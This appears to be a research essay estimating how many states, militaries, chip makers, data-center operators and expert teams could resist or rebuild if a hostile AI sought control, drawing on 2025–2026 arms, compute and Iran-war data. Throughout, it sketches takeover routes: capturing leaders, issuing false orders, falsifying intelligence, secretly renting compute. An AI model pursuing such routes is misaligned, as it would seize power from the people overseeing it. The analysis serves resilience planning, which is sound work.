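NATO is the clearest case. Its 32 members accounted for 55 percent of world military spending in 2025, and they share headquarters, war plans and communications. An American officer has always held its top military command in Europe. Each government still decides whether its troops will fight, so the alliance is not a single center as a state is. But an AI that captured the American part of the structure would know the plans and the positions of many units, and the other members would have to set up a new command while fighting. They also could not rely on NATO to act collectively, because it makes such decisions by consensus.

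Imported weapons create a slower dependence. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) found that 162 states imported major arms between 2021 and 2025, while only 66 exported any. The five largest suppliers provided 70 percent of the total. The United States provided 42 percent and was among the top three suppliers of 76 states. Taiwan bought 96 percent of its imported arms from the United States, Japan 95 percent, and South Korea, Italy and Norway 93 percent each. Pakistan got 80 percent of its imports from China, and Belarus got nearly all of its imports from Russia.

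These shares describe a country's recent imports, not its whole arsenal. South Korea buys almost all its foreign weapons from the United States, but it is also the world's ninth-largest arms exporter and could equip much of its own army. If a supplier changed sides, the fighters it had sold would become unusable gradually, as spare parts and munitions ran out, much as Britain's missiles would. A hostile supplier that controlled the aircraft's software might speed this up.

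Buying weapons from several suppliers makes a country's armed forces somewhat more independent. India divides most of its purchases between Russia, France and Israel, so if it lost any one of them, it would still have working equipment from the others. But this also means that three foreign governments know its weapons in detail. Much of Europe is moving toward reliance on a single supplier. At the end of 2025, twelve European states together had 466 American F-35 fighters on order or preselected for order.

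Intelligence and satellite services can disappear much faster than hardware. Many armed forces navigate by American GPS satellites and rely on allies for images and missile warnings. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. Ukraine kept fighting, but a week is too short to show how it would have managed without that intelligence for several months. An AI that had captured an ally might instead keep sending information but falsify it. False information could do more damage than none, because a force that knows it has lost satellite services can at least fall back on its own radars and scouts.

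### From 170 militaries to about ten

The table below applies these points to a contest lasting many months. It shows how many of the other armed forces might still function if the United States, the most common ally and supplier, sided with the AI.

| Step | Forces left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| States with armed forces | About 170 | Public counts |
| Leave out the nine nuclear-armed states, already on the list | About 160 | Public counts |
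| Keep those among the 40 largest military spenders | 32 | SIPRI's data, but the cutoff is a judgment |
| Leave out NATO members | 17 | Treating all of them as dependent is a judgment |
| Leave out states that buy most of their imported arms from the United States | 11 | Data from George and colleagues, but the cutoff is a judgment |

The 11 are Algeria, Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia, Iran, Iraq, Mexico, Singapore, Switzerland, Ukraine and Vietnam. The list wrongly includes some countries and wrongly omits others. Six of the 11 are there by default because they imported too little to rank among the 40 largest recipients of arms. Two of those six, Iraq and Switzerland, fly American fighters and would probably be removed on closer inspection. Ukraine's purchases are fairly diverse, but it relies heavily on foreign intelligence. The list excludes Türkiye because it is a NATO member, even though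 it buys its arms mostly from Germany, Spain and Italy and exports many weapons. It also omits the United Arab Emirates, for lack of data.

About ten is a reasonable estimate for a long contest. In a contest of a few weeks, most of the dependent forces would still have working equipment, and the number could be as high as 32. It could also be zero, because most of these militaries exist to defend their own territory or fight their neighbors, and very few could do anything about an AI whose essential hardware was far away. Even if the higher figures are right, these militaries matter less than the nuclear-armed states, since an AI might be able to ignore an army like Brazil's for years.

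### Iran after February 28

In all of these numbers, a state counts as one center because it has one leadership. A war in 2026 tested part of that reasoning.

On February 28, the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. Strikes on the first day killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, along with the defense minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful force separate from the regular army. If every state were a single center of power, these deaths should have come close to neutralizing Iran.

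Iran had prepared for something like this for two decades. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* traces the plan to the years after the American invasion of Iraq. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Guards from 2007 to 2019, split the military command into 31 cells, each able to function alone if the others were gone. On the second day of the war, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, described units acting in a "somewhat isolated" way on general instructions received in advance.

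*Managing chaos* (Giustozzi, 2026) draws partly on sources inside the Guards. The navy, ground forces and other branches were each running their own operations and had delegated further within themselves. Troops had left their offices and barracks to work in small teams that kept changing their meeting places. Giustozzi's sources said the death of their commander had made little difference. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the attacks did continue.

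By the eighteenth day, the United States and Israel said they had hit about 15,000 targets. Israel had just killed Ali Larijani, who headed Iran's Supreme National Security Council and was one of the most senior officials left. But *Is Iran's regime at a breaking point?* (Farhadi, 2026) describes the Revolutionary Guards as still fighting on several fronts, with provincial commands that could operate without central command. The American military counted more than 300 Iranian attacks on twelve countries over two weeks.

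The killings continued, and after a month the Israeli military counted more than 250 senior officials dead besides Khamenei, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*. More militant subordinates had often replaced them, and the street protests that the attackers hoped for had not happened. Israeli officials themselves called the regime battered but stable.

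Khamenei's son Mojtaba survived the opening strike with serious injuries and became supreme leader on March 8. The two sides announced an initial ceasefire in April. RFE/RL's *The Islamic Republic 3.0* describes Mojtaba remaining out of sight while a group of senior officials effectively ran the country, with the Guards as the decisive force. Early in the war, Giustozzi had thought chaos and state collapse were the most likely outcome, but neither had happened by the time Iran held the elder Khamenei's state funeral, four months after his death.

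### Losses and luck

Iran survived but suffered heavy losses. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reported that by the second day the attackers had struck more than 2,000 targets and Israel was claiming air superiority over Tehran. Iran's air defenses failed almost completely, and the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, soon declared that Iran's navy was "no more". Iran fired at least 20 missile barrages at Israel on February 28 but only about four over the following day.

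Analysts at the institute took the smaller number as a sign that the strikes were working and that Iranian units were struggling to coordinate. Giustozzi's sources said that the Guards were firing sparingly to make their stocks last. Both explanations may be partly right. The Iranian drone attack on Oman early in the war is better evidence of poor coordination. Araghchi said that the attack was "not our choice", so a cell firing without orders may have hit a country that the government wanted to leave alone.

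Counting 31 separate cells overstates their independence, because Iran had divided its command but not its communications network. It had routed the country's communications through a few central hubs so that it could cut off the internet during unrest. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that officials' own messages passed through the same hubs, which gave Israeli intelligence a convenient place to intercept them. Israel then used a new AI system to search the intercepted data for clues to where leaders lived and how they moved.

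It is also unclear how much the cells contributed to Iran's survival. Giustozzi points out that Iran changed its plans for retaliation twice in the first days, which suggests that somebody at the center was still making strategy. The country chose a new supreme leader in little more than a week. Israel bombed the headquarters of the assembly that chooses the leader, but its members had met online and were unharmed. Underground missile sites and a large supply of experienced officers who could be promoted also helped. A state with the same 31 cells but no successors might have done much worse.

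Iran also benefited from its enemies' limited aims. The attackers wanted to weaken the regime until it might fall, but not to occupy the country. Hegseth compared the campaign to the 2003 invasion of Iraq without the "nation-building". The attackers did not need to hold Isfahan or disarm the Guards unit by unit, so Iran could succeed just by surviving. An AI with enough machines or human allies might occupy a country as well as bomb it.

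Iran ranked only 38th in military spending in 2025, with a budget of $7.4 billion, less than 1 percent of what the United States and Israel spent between them. Yet it put pressure on the whole world economy and won economic concessions by halting tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the Gulf's oil reaches the world. Budgets can therefore be a poor measure of capability, and a slightly stricter cutoff in the table would have excluded Iran. But the pressure worked on governments that worried about oil prices. An AI might not care about oil prices unless its own supplies came through the strait.

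### What delegation can do

The war is good evidence that a state can prepare its forces to keep fighting without their leaders. If an AI tried to neutralize such a state by killing its top leaders, it could face dozens of small opponents instead of one large one. Against such an attack, Iran might count as up to 31 centers of power for a while.

The war did not test what would happen if an attacker captured the leadership instead of killing it. Every unit knew from Khamenei's death that the emergency had begun. If an AI had controlled him instead, or had sent convincing orders in his name, the same units might have stood down. Invaders have before found a captive ruler more useful than a dead one, as Pizarro did with the Inca emperor Atahualpa. Careful planners could tell their cells to ignore any order to surrender, but those cells would then also ignore a real leader who wanted to end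 a war started by mistake.

Deception would be even harder to guard against. Iran's units knew who was bombing them, and their instructions had anticipated those enemies. Standing orders for resisting an AI would have to tell local commanders how to recognize an AI attack, even if their usual communications were cut or full of false reports. An AI that made its first moves look like an attack by a neighboring country could cause local units to fire at the wrong people, and central command would be unable to stop them.

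Cells also cannot fight for long, because a provincial command cannot easily replace the missiles and drones it uses. In addition, 31 separate commands would struggle to mount a joint offensive or negotiate a settlement. In Iran, those tasks fell to the new national leadership. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran’s new leadership is younger, savvier, ruthless, and even more hard-line* (2026) quotes an Israeli analyst who thought the country had emerged more self-confident, but possibly weaker in its economy, its industries and some of its strategic capabilities. Repairing that damage will take factories, engineers and money, which splitting up a military command does not provide.

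Iran therefore still counts as one center in the table. An AI that relied entirely on killing leaders would face more than one there for some weeks, until the stocks ran low or a new leadership regained control of the cells.

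## Counting chip factories and data centers

An AI can act only while a computer is running it, so the people who control computers have a kind of power that armies lack. They could switch off the machines a hostile AI was using, or run other AI systems against it on their own machines. The most important of these machines are in *data centers*, buildings or groups of buildings that house large numbers of computers, and their chips come from a small part of the semiconductor industry. The count should therefore include the companies and governments that control the data centers and the production of these chips.

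People could still run a rival AI if only one owner with plenty of chips stayed free, but switching off an AI that has copied itself widely requires every owner of a machine it uses to take part, because a single surviving copy could spread again. When a few companies own most of the computers, a shutdown is easier to organize, but the AI also has fewer companies to capture.

### Why an AI would want them intact

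An AI needs chips and power, whereas it could usually do without its enemies' tanks. *AI data centers*, a collection of work by the computing-industry research group Epoch AI, describes warehouses of specialized chips that use as much electricity as small cities. An AI that destroyed them would lose hardware that it runs on or would need in order to grow. The deterrence proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues relies on the same dependence.

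An AI would therefore have reason to capture these places, and capture need not look like an attack. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents computers mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. An AI with money and a convincing false identity could perhaps rent computers too. The owner would keep all its staff and equipment but would be helping the AI without knowing it.

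An AI's need for chip factories and data centers probably protects their owners more early in a contest than later. Once the AI had enough chips of its own, it might rather see a hostile company's data centers wrecked than face the systems they could run.

### From 1,600 factories to five companies

SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026), a database from the semiconductor industry's trade association, covers 1,612 chip factories and production lines worldwide. About 150 are future projects, which leaves roughly 1,460. The number of separate factories is probably lower, because one site can have several lines. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook* covers 424 factories and lines that work with 300-millimeter wafers, the largest silicon discs in common use. China has more installed capacity than any other country.

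Very few of these factories can make the chips in a leading AI data center. The most advanced chips have features so small that manufacturers print them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Rallies' *ASML's Q4 Bookings Double Estimates* gives a price of 320 to 400 million euros each. heise online's *Lithography systems* names five companies among ASML's customers: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Intel and Micron of the United States.

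Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC began production at an American expansion in 2025, so its output no longer depends entirely on Taiwan. But the same management runs the factories in both places, so they count as one center. The American factories would count separately only if someone else could take them over and keep them running.

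### A chain that needs every step

TSMC cannot make a finished AI chip alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes three main components. TSMC makes the logic, which does the calculating. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it quickly to the logic. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a single package, with connections too dense for ordinary packaging.

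Engineers say that steps like these are *in series*, meaning that the whole process stops if any one of them does. Suppose a product needs five steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of surviving some disaster. The chance that the whole chain survives is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Adding factories at one step doesn't make the other four more likely to survive.

This has happened recently without any disaster. In late 2024 and early 2025, TSMC could not package chips fast enough. After it expanded, memory became the limit instead, with all three suppliers effectively sold out and the shortage likely to last through 2027. Through both shortages, the four big American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced logic capacity. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and personal computers. Chipmakers could in principle have diverted much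 of that capacity to AI, but more logic chips would not have made up for the missing packaging and memory.

Further back in the supply chain, some steps depend on a single company. According to a commentary on longform.social, ASML relies on the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT for all its optics. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* reports about 5,100 suppliers in total, and Zeiss may not be the only one without a substitute. Brookings (2026) finds similar choke points at every layer of the AI industry, from minerals and energy to models and talent. It recommends that countries manage their dependence on each other by forming alliances and widening their choice of suppliers.

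How soon losing a company would affect the chip supply depends on which production step it performs. If TSMC stopped packaging chips, supply would end once stocks of finished chips ran out. If ASML closed, chip production would stop growing long before it ended, because chipmakers could keep using their existing EUV machines until those needed parts or repairs that nobody else could provide.

The 1,460 factories and lines amount to about one center for making leading AI chips. Several companies can each halt production, but none can continue it alone, so the center resembles an alliance that needs unanimous consent to act.

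The same chain is also hard for an AI to take over. Breaking any one step would deny humanity new AI chips, but to keep getting chips for itself, the AI would need every step to keep working. The companies responsible for these steps are in the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Any of them could resist effectively by refusing to supply the AI, which would leave it with only the chips it already had. To refuse, though, a company would have to know that the AI was its customer.

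### China's chain, older factories and existing chips

China is the main exception to the single chain. Huawei designs AI chips there, SMIC fabricates them, and CXMT makes memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so the gap in computing power is wider. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 *H100-equivalents* and Nvidia's to 23 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

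Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, but that is enough to fill one of the world's largest data centers every year. China may not be able to sustain this alone. About 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch expects the stockpile to be gone by the end of the year. Huawei is making another 750,000 with a slower kind of memory, probably from CXMT. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

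China's factories probably depend on foreign machines as well. American export controls keep SMIC from buying EUV equipment, so it uses older machines. ASML has roughly 90 percent of the lithography market, according to Rallies, and probably made many of those too. In an economic model in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as the United States. But the machines are already in China and would not stop immediately if the rest of the supply chain failed. China therefore counts as a second center for making AI chips, though its output is small and it is uncertain how long production could continue.

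SMIC's work also gives some idea of what the world could do without EUV. Huawei's newest chip does about half the arithmetic of the H100, which puts it roughly four years behind Nvidia. If ASML vanished and nobody replaced it, chipmakers elsewhere could presumably do at least as well with older machines. Their chips would be several years behind and more expensive, but could still run useful AI.

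Most of the world's older chip factories make simpler parts for vehicles, radios, power equipment and weapons rather than AI chips, so they matter more to armies and to rebuilding than to a contest between AI systems. There are many more of them than there are AI chip factories, and they are in more countries. But a factory that needs imported chemicals and spare parts may not last much longer than its suppliers, and a count of factories does not show which ones need imports.

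In a contest of a few months, chip factories would barely affect the number of resisting centers, because data centers could run for a long time on the chips they already have, even if all production stopped. AI hardware generally lasts for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and most of the world's stock is new because sales have grown so fast.

Over a year or more, chip factories could decide the outcome. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same pace, nine months of production equals all the computing power that existed at the start. An AI that took over the factories and kept them growing could therefore match everyone else's computers combined in about nine months, plus the weeks or months it takes to install new chips. Its opponents could not replace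 what they lost. Keeping up that growth during a global conflict would be difficult, so nine months is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

### Counting computers by site

The number of data centers depends on which kinds are counted. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but many of these probably have few AI chips. Epoch AI's database covers only large sites with specialized AI hardware, and it listed 99 in late November 2026. Together, those sites could supply their computers with 15.7 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak use of 11 gigawatts.

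Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first on November 6 with 1,037 megawatts, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with 946. Less than three weeks later, Epoch's database listed Colossus 2 first with 1,246 megawatts. Epoch estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the exact order means little. Capacity is clearly concentrated, though, with the five largest of the 99 sites holding 28 percent of the total.

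The database is also incomplete. In September, when it had 86 sites, Epoch estimated that they contained about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest was perhaps in smaller buildings that are harder to find. Some of those computers might stay out of an AI's control, but they would also make a shutdown harder, because there is no public list of all the machines that people would have to turn off.

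A chip factory or data center normally takes orders from a company's head office, so it should not count as an independent center of power. Its staff could still cut the power on their own initiative, but like Iran's provincial cells, they would need to recognize the emergency and have instructions in advance.

### Counting by operator

The company that owns the chips usually makes the decision. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The rest belongs to SpaceXAI, Chinese companies, firms that specialize in renting out chips, and many smaller buyers. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about a quarter of all the AI computing power companies have bought since 2022.

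Often one company owns a data center's chips and another uses them. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Either company could stop a hostile AI at that site, so if an AI captured OpenAI, Oracle could still turn the machines off. But running a rival AI there would require both companies to be free to act, since OpenAI has the model and Oracle has the computers.

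Epoch AI judges that most of this capacity probably goes to purposes other than the work of leading AI developers. Google and Meta, for example, use many chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. In an emergency, they could presumably switch those chips to more urgent work, though engineers would need time to do it.

### Counting by legal jurisdiction

A government can give orders to companies on its territory, so one could also count governments. Epoch AI studied customs and production records and concluded that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China (summarized in *Geopolitics of AI*). Its earlier estimate, based on known clusters of chips in May 2025, was about three quarters for the United States and 15 percent for China. Smuggling makes China's share hard to measure. Epoch's median estimate is that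 smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of all the computing power in the country.

That leaves less than a fifth for everyone else, but it is spread fairly widely. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, studied which countries host AI computers, because hosting them gives a state some power over how people develop and use AI. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a later paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, extends the method to nine cloud companies with about 70 percent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the companies offered AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training models.

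A government does not necessarily have full control of the data centers on its soil. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but their projects accounted for 48 percent of the total investment, and 56 percent of the investment in projects with a reported use in AI. Both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data stored abroad. The paper suggests that governments could also have operators record how customers use the data centers' computers and enforce limits on that use.

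If American companies run about half of the AI computers outside the United States and China, American law applies to roughly 80 percent of the world total. This figure is rough because it treats investment as a stand-in for chips, the data stop in 2024, and Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects. They also point out that a legal claim means little unless a government can enforce it.

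A data center under two governments is in much the same position as one with a separate owner and user. Either government might be able to order a shutdown or prevent the data center from being used against an AI. If an AI had captured the American government, a country that had paid for a data center run by an American company could lose access to its own computers. The country might have to seize the building and learn to run the data center without the company's help.

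### Counting by chip supplier

Counting suppliers gives the smallest number. Stanford HAI attributes more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest and Huawei a small but growing part. Epoch tracks five main chip designers, these four and AMD. But TSMC makes both Nvidia's chips and Google's in-house chips, which provide about three quarters of Google's computing power. Counting manufacturers instead of designers leaves one large supplier, TSMC, and a small one in China.

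Installed chips keep working even if their supplier shuts down. This count is therefore much more useful for judging who could replace worn-out hardware in five years than for judging who could resist an AI this month. It would matter sooner if a supplier's chips or software shared a fault that an AI could exploit.

| Way of counting | What the figures show | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| By site | 99 large AI sites, probably with less than half of the world's computing power | Hundreds or more |
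| By operator | Five companies own 71 percent | About seven large owners |
| By jurisdiction | 72 percent in the United States, about 10 percent in China | Two large, about 30 small |
| By chip supplier | Nvidia designs over 60 percent, TSMC makes almost all leading chips | Five designers, one or two manufacturers |

The seven large owners are the five American companies, SpaceXAI, and China's companies counted as one. This count is the most useful of the four for a contest lasting days or weeks, because each owner could switch off its machines or turn them against an AI without asking the others. The count assumes that all seven have access to a capable model.

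Adding all seven to the list of states would overstate the number of independent centers. Six are American and could defy a captured American government only until it sent police or cut off their electricity. Like Britain's nuclear force, they count separately from the United States at first and together with it later. The seventh is China, which is already on the list. In a contest lasting many months, the data centers therefore add few new centers of power and mainly make the United States and China more capable.

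### What open-weight models add

Without good software to run on them, chips are useless against an AI. If only a few companies had capable models, everyone else would need their permission to use one, and an AI that captured those companies could withdraw it. An *open-weight model* removes this problem because its developer publishes the files and anyone can run them on their own computers. Users who have downloaded a copy can keep using it even if the developer collapses or changes sides, and they don't need an internet connection.

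Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that these models have been about four months behind leading closed models since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. The average gap in ability was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the comparison covers only models that the public can use. A hostile AI might come from a stronger, unreleased system, and it might keep improving while the downloaded copies stayed the same.

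The hardware needed to run a large AI model is expensive but not rare. The largest models whose size is public have around a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Stored at one byte each, these take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and costs roughly $40,000, so four of them could hold such a model, with some room left for its working data. Eight of the older H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, would also be just enough. A university or a medium-sized company could afford either set.

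Smaller models need even less. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A single chip could hold it. It may still be less capable than Grok 4 overall, and a model of this size would probably be more useful for running a hospital or a repair shop than for outwitting a hostile AI.

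Most groups with an open-weight model could run it and adapt it to their needs but could not build its successor, because training a leading system takes tens of thousands of chips and developers seldom publish everything they did. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's data, 80 came without their training code, and only four had fully open code.

A group with four chips and a downloaded model is not a resisting center, because it could run only one copy, or a few, against an AI that might have millions of chips. Open-weight models would help more with governments and armies that already pass the capability test but rely on a foreign company for their AI. In the invented world of five countries, Dorn could replace part of Bresk's software with an open-weight model on its own computers, though it would still need Bresk's satellites. The 33 countries with AI chips in their cloud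 data centers are the most likely to benefit, if they could keep control of the machines.

China may already be able to do without American suppliers at this stage. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is a small fraction of Colossus 2's capacity but enough to run thousands of copies of a very large model.

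There are fewer independent groups than downloads, because copies of one model have the same weaknesses. An AI that learned to fool one copy could probably fool the others. It could also study openly released models before its opponents used them. A government that wanted a dependable adviser would do better to run several models from different developers and have people check where the models disagree.

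## Counting the people and places that could rebuild

A country that lost its army and data centers could eventually replace both if it still had people who knew how to build them and somewhere for those people to live and work. Such people and places make up much of the list of rebuilding centers.

### Millions of researchers, about twenty teams

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, collects the standard figures on research staff. Its 2021 science report estimated that the world had just under 9 million researchers in 2018, counting two half-time researchers as one. According to Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021), the number had risen by 13.7 percent in four years. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would now be above 11 million.

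China, the European Union and the United States had about three fifths of the world's researchers in 2018. The United States and China accounted for about 63 percent of the growth in global research spending in the four years to 2018. South Korea has more than 9,000 researchers per million people, while many poor countries have fewer than 100.

The total number of researchers is a poor guide to the number of centers. It includes historians, economists and developers of consumer products, and most of them work for institutions that would close without government or company funding. A research community counts as a center only if it could carry on by itself in a field that a recovering society needs, such as power engineering or drug manufacturing. Dozens of countries probably have such a community for technologies that are several decades old.

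Very few organizations have the skills to help rebuild the newest technologies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest public AI models. There is no official list of developers able to train a leading model, but a generous count that included everyone within about a year of those three might reach 10 to 20, nearly all in the United States and China. About six companies have shown that they can run an advanced chip factory: the five known customers for ASML's most advanced machines, and SMIC in China. In total, roughly 20 organizations have skills that millions of researchers elsewhere lack, and none of them could recreate the whole supply chain on its own.

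### What documents leave out

A surviving library could not fully replace these teams, because it would lack their *tacit knowledge*. This is skill that nobody has put into words, perhaps because nobody can, and that people pass on mainly by working together. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can write down, copy and send to strangers. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* applies their definitions to the question of where countries get the workforce for a nuclear program.

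In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi published a study of how much of nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. They wrote in The Independent, a British newspaper, that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb itself would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

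Later programs also took longer than one would expect if a written design were enough to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until 1949. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, first tested a bomb in 1952. Both countries also had to produce the plutonium, so a lack of tacit knowledge can't account for the whole delay.

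MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and retired without training successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. A country that wanted them later would have to redo much of the work, though its scientists would at least know that a bomb was possible, which those on the Manhattan Project did not. New nuclear states have also trained their own specialists, so people can recover lost tacit knowledge if they have enough time, money and materials.

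An archive of technical papers counts as a rebuilding center only if it has practiced people to use it. A group of experts does not count if each knows only part of a process and the rest of the team is gone. An open-weight AI model might help with both problems by explaining old documents and coaching beginners. But developers train such models largely on what people have written down, so the models are likely to be weakest on skills that nobody recorded. Survivors would also need working computers to run them.

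### How many people a technology needs

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a way to calculate how large a group must be to retain a skill. He started from a puzzle about Tasmania, a large island south of Australia that rising seas cut off from the mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometers to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and canoes sewn from bark.

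Archaeological evidence suggests that the Tasmanians' ancestors once knew more. At Rocky Cape, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones also disappeared about 3,800 years ago, although Henrich acknowledges an argument that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals. Stone tools, which are simpler to make, seem to have improved.

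Henrich's explanation is that copying a skill usually makes it slightly worse. Suppose N people each try to imitate the best toolmaker they know. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, by an amount β, so an occasional learner does better than the teacher through luck or experiment, and the next generation can imitate that person instead. A larger group has more chances of producing such a learner. The change in average skill per generation is

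Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The group improves when this is positive and loses the skill when it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the smallest number of learners that can maintain the skill:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill with an α/β ratio of 7 needs about 620 learners, one with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,670, and one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had around 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. After leaving out children, older people and one sex, he estimated that about 800 were learning any given craft. By this formula, 800 learners could keep a skill with a ratio of 7 but would gradually lose skills with ratios of 8 or 9.

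Several researchers dispute both the history and the model. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept making more complex things, including clothes and canoes. The paper also reports an experiment in which successive groups of people made paper planes. Planes flew farther over the generations when each participant could learn from one earlier plane-maker, but not when participants could learn from two or four. The extra examples may have overloaded their memories.

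Other critics point to small populations that have kept very complex technologies. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* summarizes this objection, along with evidence that population size has a weaker effect under more realistic assumptions. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that population size matters much less under a different definition of complexity, taken from the economist Herbert Simon. Defenders of the theory reply that the critics overlook findings linking population size to rates of innovation.

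Henrich's formula therefore cannot give a reliable minimum for a modern industry. Nobody has measured α and β for welding or chipmaking, and Tasmanians had no written instructions, which presumably make copying more accurate. The losses in Tasmania also took thousands of years. A modern community would have to worry much sooner about specialists dying or retiring before training anyone.

The number of different skills is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of people each one needs. Suppose an industry depends on 500 specialties, and each needs 40 practitioners to survive accidents and retirements. The industry would need 20,000 specialists, plus the people who grew their food, treated their illnesses and taught their children. Advanced chips may require far more than 500 specialties, given how many suppliers ASML has. A town of 20,000 might keep a good machine shop and a small power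 station running. The species might survive with far fewer people than its industries need.

### Skills that could fade without an attack

In Henrich's model, N is the number of people learning a skill, which can fall even while the population grows. If AI systems did most of the programming and research, fewer people would learn to do them well, and the number of groups able to rebuild would shrink even if no AI attacked them.

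People are still closely involved for now. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, finds no significant end-to-end speedup of AI research. But people who steer code changes may get little practice writing code, so the 88 percent figure probably overstates how well the company's engineers are maintaining their hands-on skills.

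OpenAI has moved further toward automating research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed at three quarters of the complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

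In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation," in which machines take over the routine work that keeps operators in practice, but the operators must still handle emergencies. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that removing an AI system does not bring back the abilities it displaced, since the skilled staff may have left and those who remain may no longer trust their own judgment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI research, where people might lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems in advanced systems.

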